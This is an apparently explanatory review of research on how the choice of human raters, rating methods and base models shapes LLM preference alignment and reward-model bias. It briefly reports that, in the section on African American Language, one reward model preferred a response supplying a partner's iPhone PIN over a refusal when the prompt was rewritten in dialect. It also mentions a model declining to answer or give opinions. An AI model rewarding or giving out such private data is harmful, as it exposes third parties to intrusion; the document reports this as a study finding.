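For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each one on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Unlike PRISM's participants, the groups did not choose different topics, because everyone's responses came from the same pool of 1,761.

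Raters had plenty to disagree about in the responses, which came from a language model without safety filtering. Some responses followed an instruction to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. One response to a question about why women are such a pain described them as caring, nurturing and "a blessing and a gift to humanity", which a rater could find warm, stereotyped or both. Ordinary chatbot responses are more alike, as Zhang and colleagues found, so the differences between groups may be larger here than in a typical preference dataset.

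For each comparison, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses. The last column of the table gives the average difference in scores on a 100-point scale.

| Groups | Quality | Difference in ratings | Difference between the trained models |
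|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of giving a higher rating were 18% lower | Women's model scored 3.4 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds were 27% higher | Liberals' model scored 5.0 points more aware |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | Black raters' odds were 44% higher | White raters' model scored 4.7 points more aware |

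Ali and colleagues write that men found responses 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 50% of women call a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Similarly, if half of the comparison group call a response emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives and 59% of Black raters would. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

All three differences between the trained models were statistically significant. However, the seven models in each comparison learned from the same people's ratings. The result therefore doesn't depend on any one model, but it might not hold for a new sample of raters. Only 138 participants were Black, so that comparison used at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness from each group. The experiment also didn't train models on two random halves of the raters, which would have shown how much such models differ by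 chance.

The differences also come from replacing one group entirely with another, a much bigger change than most recruitment errors would cause. If the effect is proportional to the mix of raters, a pool that is 70% male instead of 50% male would raise the toxicity score by only about 0.7 points.

### What counts as an improvement

Ali and colleagues describe the higher emotional awareness and lower toxicity of the models trained on liberal, White and female raters as improvements. Both findings rely on ratings by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told it to act as a fairness and safety researcher, gave it a definition of toxic language, and asked it to score toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as yes or no. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its ratings 85% of the time on average.

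GPT-4o-mini judged the new models and nobody from the six groups rated them, which makes one result hard to interpret. Black raters were more likely than White raters to call a response emotionally aware, yet the model trained on their ratings scored lower for awareness, possibly because generous raters approve more mediocre responses and the model learns a lower standard. But Ali and colleagues also cite research suggesting that Black Americans often pay closer attention to emotional nuance in conversations with AI. If so, Black raters may have recognized something in the responses that GPT-4o-mini did not detect, and their model may have scored lower because it learned to produce it.

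Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking members of both groups to compare the two models without knowing which is which. If both groups preferred the same model, one group's ratings would be better training data. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, the difference would reflect what the groups value, and neither model would be better for everyone.

In an earlier experiment, *Whose Preferences?* (2024), people compared two sentences and said how a content moderation system should treat them. Their answers varied with age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, even when the question was what the average American would think. Models trained on different groups' answers differed significantly in how accurately they predicted preferences on a common test set. Letting those models vote on each case improved accuracy for several combinations of traits.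 This is better evidence that the choice of raters affects how well a model represents people, but the models only predicted preferences and did not write responses.

### Rating scales and disagreement

Some technical choices mattered more than who the raters were. About three people rated each response in Ali and colleagues' dataset, and their toxicity ratings usually differed. The researchers tried five ways of handling these disagreements and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

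| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| The average rating for each response | 22.9 |
| The majority vote for each response | 15.8 |
| One person's rating for each response | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Models trained on every rating and models trained on the majority vote differed by 8.4 points, about two and a half times the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains meaningful information and that a majority vote suppresses it.

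The five methods also use different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gives about 5,475 labels, while a majority vote leaves one label for each of the 1,761 responses. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so requiring full agreement leaves only about 260. The small amount of data could be the main reason full agreement did poorly.

Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per response and removes the disagreement. With only three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority. If the ratings are 1, 3 and 4, the majority method picks one of them at random, while the average uses all three. This may explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. The benefit of keeping every rating may therefore come from using everyone's answers rather than from preserving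 their disagreement.

The rating scale had a smaller effect. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 22.5 for three-point ratings and 19.8 for yes-or-no ratings. The researchers created the shorter scales by converting the five-point answers. They dropped neutral answers from the yes-or-no version, which left it with less data. The choice of algorithm had the largest effect. When they trained for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, compared with 2.0 for group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

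A model can become less toxic without more closely matching what the raters wanted, since some of them may have preferred blunter responses than the best-scoring model gives. These comparisons show that a developer's technical choices can change a model more than replacing all its female raters with men does, but they don't show which choice represents the raters best.

### Choosing raters by lottery

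Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a group that resembles the public. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to PRISM and called their method Democratic Preference Optimization.

They began with quotas based on the US adult population for seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The number of panel members in each category had to be within 10% of its target. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 of the 1,394 raters with usable data. The quotas apply to one trait at a time, so a panel can have the right numbers of older people and graduates but too few older graduates.

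Many different panels can meet the quotas. A computer assigns each possible panel a probability to make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. People with the same seven traits get the same chance. The researchers then draw one panel and train only on its members' comparisons, counting each member equally.

Drawing a panel discards most of the data, so they also derived a weighted version that uses everyone. Let L_i be the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, which is lower when the model fits that rater's picks better. If the panel has k members, its loss is the sum of its members' L_i divided by k. Rater i is on the panel with probability π_i, so the average loss over all possible draws is

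(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / k

This is the loss from training on all n raters and giving each one a weight equal to their chance of selection.

Suppose a pool has two members of group A and eight of group B, and a panel of four needs two from each. Both members of A are on every panel, so each has a weight of 1. Each member of B is on a quarter of the panels, so each has a weight of 0.25. Ordinary reweighting gives the same 4 to 1 ratio, because the pool has four members of B for every member of A.

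Weighting should also make the result less dependent on a few people. In this example, the effective number of raters is 6.4 in the weighted pool and four on a panel. In general, no rater's chance of selection can exceed 1, so the effective number is never smaller than the number of people on the panel. The weighted version should therefore do about as well as a typical panel, or better.

### Why one panel beat everyone

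Sana and colleagues trained language models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on each set of ratings. They evaluated the models against 75 principles that a sample of Americans had helped to write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and the models answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question from best to worst five times.

Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the panel's model beat the model trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted version beat it in 52.0%. The table shows how many of the other four models each model beat on average. PRISM's US sample is the subset that its creators marked as representative of the US.

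| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for all three model sizes. Weighting gained 2.0 points over an even split, only about a sixth of the panel's 11.8-point gain. If the panel did better because it resembled the public, weighting should have brought most of the same benefit.

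The amount of data could explain the difference. Among the four trained models, those with less data did better. Sana and colleagues gave every model the same number of training updates, so the model trained on everyone's comparisons went through them twice, while the panel's model went through its much smaller set about 20 times. That repetition could have made the panel's model fit its data more closely, regardless of who was on the panel.

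The models trained on small datasets had changed more during training, so the researchers retrained them with fewer updates until the size of the change matched that of the other models. The models still ranked in the same order, and the panel's lead over the US sample fell only slightly. But the retrained panel model still went through its data about 12 times. The experiment didn't include a better control, which would be a model trained in the same way on data from 145 raters drawn at random, without quotas.

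Chance could also explain the result, because the researchers drew only one panel. The margin of error for its win rate, about 1.6 points, reflects variation in the judge's rankings but not in who was drawn for the panel. The formula for the weights makes the two versions' training losses equal only on average over many draws, so a single panel could still do better by luck. Even with equal losses, the finished models could differ in quality, so some difference between the two versions would not contradict the formula.

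The panel also resembled the US public less than its quotas suggest. PRISM recorded only 56 of the 145 members as being in the US and 27 in the UK. A British rater can fill an age or education quota but may hold different views from an American of the same age and education. Yet the panel's model beat the one trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time. Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery covered scarce groups better, but the smaller dataset is at least as plausible an explanation.

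The weighting result is smaller but easier to believe, because both models used the same comparisons. In the unweighted model, raters who contributed more comparisons had more influence. The weighted model corrected for this as well as for demographic balance, so some of the 2-point gain may come from that correction.

Finally, the same AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, and no people checked its rankings. It ranked each set of answers five times with fairly consistent results and only mildly preferred longer answers, but Americans might still disagree with its rankings. Many of the principles describe qualities that almost anyone would want, such as clarity and friendliness, so a model could win because its answers were better written rather than because they reflected the public's values.

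### Principles written by the public

The standard of comparison came from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. In it, 1,002 US adults proposed the principles for a version of Constitutional AI and voted on each other's suggestions.

The sample roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not allow the researchers to balance it by race. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because unscreened trials had produced poor data. In early 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screening may have excluded a large part of the public.

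Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and suggestions that training could not carry out. Software used the participants' votes to sort them into two opinion groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with each statement by the share of the other group that agreed.

Suppose 98% of the larger opinion group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement. Its score is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 0.59, which is below the project's effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. If the larger group contains 80% of participants, the rejected statement has about 90% support overall, compared with 86% for the accepted one. The formula prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one.

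*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The protection covers only the groups the software identifies. If 5% of people in each group strongly oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.90 and is easily included.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness, so the experiment changed who chose the principles but not who did the rating. The two sets shared about half of their ideas. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

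The two models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and religion. Paid raters' comparisons showed no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model based on Anthropic's principles had a barely significant lead of 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

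The public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to follow their wishes without wanting it to share their politics, so a model that does what the public asked could score lower on a test of whether its opinions match the public's.

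The researchers did not directly measure how closely the public model followed its principles, but they did find suggestive examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles.

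### A reward model for each group

Even with better recruitment, a single reward model still averages over people who disagree. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a separate reward model for each group and then improving the language model for whichever group it serves worst.

The researchers first showed how sharing one reward model among all raters affects a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters, with instructions that gave each group different tastes. They varied the size of the groups and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

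| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority had occurred by the time the majority was twice as large, when the model's predictions for the minority were already no better than chance. Improving the balance from 10:1 to 2:1 would have raised accuracy for the minority by only about 7 points. Groups of real people would probably lose less, because they agree on many questions, whereas the researchers chose these two groups to differ.

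MaxMin-RLHF can group raters without labels showing who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. With the simulated raters, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. During the final training, it repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the language model the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

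In one test, again judged by GPT-4, the minority group preferred the resulting model to the original in 60% of comparisons. With a single reward model, this fell to 52% when training used equal numbers from each group, and to 45% when the majority was ten times as large. The test used only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points.

It is also unclear what being worst off means when each group has its own scores. A Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so the developer has to choose a zero point for each group. Suppose group A's reward model puts response x 1.39 above response y, and group B's puts x 0.85 below y. Ignoring the drift penalty, the result depends entirely on that choice:

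| Where the developer sets zero | What the trained model gives |
|---|---|
| At y, for both groups | Always y |
| At x, for both groups | Always x |
| Halfway between x and y, for each group | Each response half the time |

If y counts as zero, B's score is negative whenever the model gives x, so the method avoids x. If x counts as zero, A's score is negative whenever the model gives y, so the method avoids y. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that raters' picks alone don't determine the zero point, and they assume a form of reward model that makes the groups' scores comparable. That assumption makes the calculation possible but doesn't show that equal scores mean equal satisfaction.

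Their main concern is that MaxMin-RLHF serves small groups poorly. They repeated one of its experiments on movie reviews and found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before the results for the two groups became similar. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so if the minority supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its model has 100 to learn from. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it would be about ten times as large as with all 10,000.

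Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a shared set of features from everyone's comparisons and estimates only how much each group values each feature. For example, comparisons from the whole pool could teach the model to recognize a concise review, and the minority's own comparisons would show how much the minority cares about conciseness.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on movie reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted concise text and the minority wanted a mixture of positive and concise text. For the mathematics problems, the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions, but both groups gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score.

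| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. In the mathematics task, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, probably because the majority's comparisons largely determine the shared features, which left out some of what the minority wanted. For the minority, neither method came close to a model trained on the true scores, which reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

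These groups were also artificial. The researchers wrote a formula for each group's taste and used it to generate the group's picks, so they knew how many groups there were, who belonged to each, and that the groups had something in common. With real raters, a developer would have to infer all of this from the data, and the smallest groups would provide the least evidence.

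## Audits of finished reward models: whose views score highest

Training experiments require control over who does the rating, but an audit requires only the finished reward model. The auditor uses the model to score texts linked to known groups of people, such as opinion poll answers, sentences in a dialect, or responses that group members rated highly, and compares the scores. Outsiders can audit any published reward model this way, even if its developer disclosed nothing about the raters.

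### From poll answers to scores

Suppose a poll question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people chose them. The auditor gives the reward model the question with each answer in turn, then converts the four scores into shares by dividing each e^score by the sum of all four. If the model's shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, people would have to move an average of one step along the scale for their answers to match the model's. The largest possible average move is three steps, so the match score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

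Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* to study language models, using the probability a model assigned to each answer instead of a reward score. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew's US polls, and compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models differed from the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

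Models trained on human feedback matched the public's views less closely than models with only pretraining. They also shifted toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, but for the political groups this mostly meant that the match with liberals fell less than the match with others. The table compares two OpenAI models.

| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) |
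|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The match was worse partly because text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on a single answer to some questions, such as giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Training with a weak drift penalty can have this effect, whoever the raters are. The researchers also had only the vendors' incomplete descriptions of how the models differed, so the comparison can't show that raters' choices caused the shift.

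### Reward models and US opinion

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the method to seven open reward models: Beaver, PairRM, Starling, UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant. On 493 OpinionQA questions, the models' scores best matched the opinions of Southerners with little formal education. People with family incomes under $30,000 also ranked high for agreement with the models, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

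This is almost the reverse of the earlier shift toward educated and wealthy people. Both findings can be right, because they concern different companies' models and different stages of training. Together they show that human feedback does not always favor the views of the educated.

Elle also checked whether the seven models ranked the groups in the same order. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.45 for regions and 0.42 for education. The result about Southerners with little education therefore depends on two traits that the models agreed on much less.

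The match depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model. But a high match can be misleading. If 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, a reward model that scores both answers equally gets a match of 0.9. A model that scores yes 2.2 points higher converts to 90% yes and gets only 0.7, although it ranks the answers as most people do. Groups whose members are evenly divided will also look close to any model with nearly equal scores. Auditors could check for this by including a hypothetical model that scores every answer the same.

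Elle then tried to steer the models by adding to the prompt a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a question and answer stating the person's background. The changes were small, and most models matched a group's views better without the added text. Santurkar and colleagues found modest improvements when they steered language models similarly. A developer therefore can't count on correcting a skewed reward model by describing the intended public in the prompt.

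### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the US and Canada. They started with RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, and removed the programming questions. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and responses with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

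Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt was rewritten as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model gave the higher score to a response that supplied a PIN.

The researchers also compared the scores of each text before and after the rewrite. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But the results were mixed for texts that people had written in African American Language and other people had translated into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

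Neither test is ideal. The human-written texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they were unlike what a reward model normally scores. The software sometimes produced odd spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload", so part of the penalty may have been for apparent typing errors. Adding an equal number of ordinary misspellings to the mainstream texts would show how much of the penalty was due to such errors.

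When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models still scored responses in mainstream English higher. That could match what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because someone who asks a question in their own dialect still wants the better answer.

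### Agreement with people's own ratings

Poll answers and rewritten texts are indirect evidence of what groups want from a chatbot. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM participants' ratings of chatbot responses. For each pair of responses, they checked whether a reward model gave the higher score to the one the participant had rated higher. They then calculated each group's agreement rate and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. The table shows the range of these gaps across nine reward models, in percentage points.

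| Trait | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |

The largest gaps are the least reliable because they involve very small groups. PRISM has only three Sikh, five Hindu and six folk-religion participants, and five people with basic English. If three people supplied 150 comparisons, the margin of error for their group would be about 8 points, even if each comparison were independent. Chance alone would also produce a gap well above zero between the highest and lowest of ten groups. The gaps between regions are more credible because most regions had dozens or hundreds of participants.

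Even a real gap in agreement can arise between groups with the same tastes, because one group may answer at random more often. PRISM participants also chose their own topics, so some groups may have asked questions on which any model would do worse. Li and colleagues could have narrowed down the explanation by comparing groups on near-identical prompts, or by adjusting for how consistently each group rated.

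A second test used GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, in up to 50 words, and a reward model to score the answers. Nonreligious answers averaged 0.90 points more than Buddhist ones. In a Bradley-Terry model, that difference means 71% of raters would pick the nonreligious answer. Answers written from an American perspective averaged 0.80 points more than Latin American ones. But GPT-4o may have written some groups' answers less well or as caricatures, so their lower scores may reflect the writing instead of the views.

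In a check on real statements by institutions in seven countries, Canadian statements had the second-lowest average score, although GPT-4o's answers from a North American perspective had scored second-highest of ten regions. Li and colleagues read this check as support for their findings because scores again varied by country. It does support their finding that scores differ by region, but not the order in which they ranked the regions.

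### An attempted repair

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the differences. Their method, FaRM, retrains a reward model to give equal scores to answers written for different groups. It minimizes

(1 − λ) × (average squared difference in scores) + λ × (squared change in the model's parameters)

where λ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its original state. For a reward model based on Llama 3.2, the average gap in agreement across the nine traits fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Its scores on four parts of RewardBench fell by 5 to 11 points. For a smaller model based on Gemma, the gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points, and the benchmark scores fell by 3 to 6.

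Some of the apparent gain in fairness may come from making the model worse for everyone. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have no gap between groups, but it would be useless. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that agreement rose for some poorly matched groups but could fall slightly for well-matched ones. They also tried several values of λ and reported the one that did best on the test data, which makes the result look better than it would on new data.

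### Tracing a skew to its source

An audit measures the combined effect of several possible causes, so a developer who finds a skew still needs to work out where it came from. The raters may differ from the target population, or they may have followed instructions to reward a certain kind of answer. The prompts may have left out subjects on which groups disagree. The base model may also have learned the skew from its pretraining text.

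Suppose an auditor measures how much higher two published reward models score secular answers than religious ones. The first uses Llama and ratings from pool A, and the gap is 0.9. The second uses Gemma and ratings from pool B, and the gap is zero. Only by training the two missing combinations could a researcher separate the effects:

| | Ratings from pool A | Ratings from pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.9 | 0.5 |
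| Gemma | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In this example, changing the raters accounts for 0.4 of the difference and changing the base model for 0.5. The auditor has only the first and last cells, so might easily attribute the whole difference to the raters.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the base model by training reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They then scored every entry in the models' vocabularies as a one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The pretrained models' word probabilities showed the same split, so the difference existed before preference training.

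Ratings narrowed the gap but did not always close it. With 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than PRISM contains, to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, remained different even then. One-word answers are a narrow test, and these word categories do not represent the opinions of demographic groups. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that two developers could use identical ratings and get reward models with different values.

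Comparing published models gives weaker evidence of the same kind. Two models that Li and colleagues audited use the same Mistral base but different preference data, and their gaps by location are 8.1 and 5.1 points. Two others share a preference dataset but use Llama and Gemma, and their gaps by gender are 1.1 and 4.6 points. Both the data and the base model appear to matter, but the second pair also differs in size and training method.

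A finished language model's skew may also come from an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitates example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models throughout training and had GPT-4o classify the models' answers on contested topics. Imitating one set of chatbot conversations raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, while imitating a different set raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points.

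Training on a standard preference dataset afterward usually changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same positions, so the choices between them contained little information about values. But with one algorithm, the share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 27 points. The shift that Santurkar and colleagues observed could therefore have come from training on example answers, comparisons or both.

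The training method can change the result too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained language models on poll answers, varying the share that reflected one group's majority view from 0% to 100%. When answering directly, all the models leaned further toward the larger group than the data did on questions covered in training. The size of this effect depended more on the training method than on the base model or the trait that defined the groups. Having the models reason before answering brought their answers much closer to the proportions in the data.

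Experiments that train the same base model on different groups' ratings, like those described earlier, isolate the effect of the raters. A developer could isolate the effect of the instructions by randomly assigning raters from one pool to different versions of them, and the effect of the prompts by varying the questions while keeping the pool and instructions the same. Each comparison also needs a control, such as models trained on random halves of one dataset.

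To look for the source of a reward model's error without retraining it, a developer could ask the original rater pool and a random sample of the target population to judge the same new responses, then compare both sets of picks with the model's scores. If the scores match the pool's picks but not the sample's, the pool is the likely source. If they match neither, recruiting better raters may not be enough, and the developer should also examine the base model and the training method.

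## Observations from live systems: how raters behave in practice

Some raters whose judgments feed real products and rankings have a chatbot do their work, some rush to meet a time limit, and some vote for fun. Reporters, a labor union, academics and the companies themselves have described these habits. Their accounts are good evidence that each habit exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is or how much it changes the finished models.

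### Raters who let AI answer

After Amazon announced Mechanical Turk's closure, The Next Web cited a finding that up to 46% of the site's workers used AI. The figure comes from a small study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), which paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human summaries written for an earlier study, then applied it to 46 new summaries. It labelled 21 of them (46%) as AI-written at a threshold of 50% confidence, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, the margins of error are about 15 and 13 percentage points.

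Keystroke records support the estimate. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Another 13 summaries contained pasted text but had little in common with the original abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of those as AI-written.

The range of 33% to 46% may not apply to ratings, because AI saves much less time on them. Pasting a writing task into a chatbot takes seconds and saves a worker the minutes needed to write 100 words. To get a chatbot's opinion of two responses, a rater has to copy the prompt and both responses, which is slower than clicking at random. Careless work was also common before workers could use chatbots. *Mechanical Turk*, a 2021 blog post by Gureckis, describes a study that had to exclude nearly 40% of its participants for failing simple questions about physical reasoning.

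Some raters now have to write as well as choose. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. Raters can save time by using AI for the summary and the critique, but a rater who asks a chatbot for a critique may also adopt its verdict.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the summarizing task on Prolific, the platform that supplied PRISM's participants. About a third of 168 workers used AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 workers to different conditions. About 28% used AI when there were no restrictions, compared with 16% when the researchers asked them directly not to and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Asking workers afterward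 was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose AI use was clearest admitted it.

The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones (40% compared with 31%), but they were more alike. That may be acceptable for summaries, but in a survey of values the similarity would hide unusual opinions. Workers aged 25 were about 5 percentage points more likely to use AI than those aged 55, so removing everyone who used it would make the pool a little older.

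### Dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that some people who train ChatGPT were also using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that hires contractors for AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

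The reports don't show how many contractors use AI. Some of the projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so "tons" could still be a small share. The number of dismissals also depends on what reviewers can detect. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. Most of these signs appear only in writing. If a contractor writes the critiques but lets a chatbot choose the best response, the only clue may be the contractor's speed.

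Judging by such signs can also get honest workers dismissed. Suppose 10% of contractors use AI, and reviewers catch half of them but wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. Reviewers would then wrongly suspect 4.5% of all contractors, almost as many as the 5% they catch.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. One person's account can't show how common sabotage is. If 60% of raters prefer response x, a saboteur who reverses a typical rater's choices lowers the measured share preferring x twice as much as someone who clicks at random.

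### How a model's preferences return to its training data

Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y, but the chatbot that some raters consult picks x only 10% of the time. The table shows what happens as more raters copy its choice. The last column assumes a weak drift penalty (τ = 0.1) and a starting model that gives each response equally often.

| Raters who copy the chatbot | Share of picks for x | How often the trained model gives x |
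|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 55% | 88% |
| 1 in 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 3 | 43% | 6% |

If raters consult the model they are helping to train, the effect on the next version depends on how many copy its answers. If a tenth or a fifth of them copy, the next version favors y less than the model they consulted. If a third copy, the next version picks x only 6% of the time instead of 10%, and raters who copy that version carry its stronger preference for y into the next dataset. Even if a later version never picked x, x would still make up 40% of the raters' picks, as long as the other two-thirds answer for themselves and keep the same tastes.

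The usual checks would probably miss raters who copy a chatbot's answers. These raters may match the census perfectly, so quotas and reweighting wouldn't help. A chatbot can also answer attention checks correctly, and it may be more consistent than a person when a question is repeated. Developers who openly choose AI feedback at least know which answers came from a model, can control its instructions, and don't pay human rates for its answers.

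### Pay, time limits and unclear scoring

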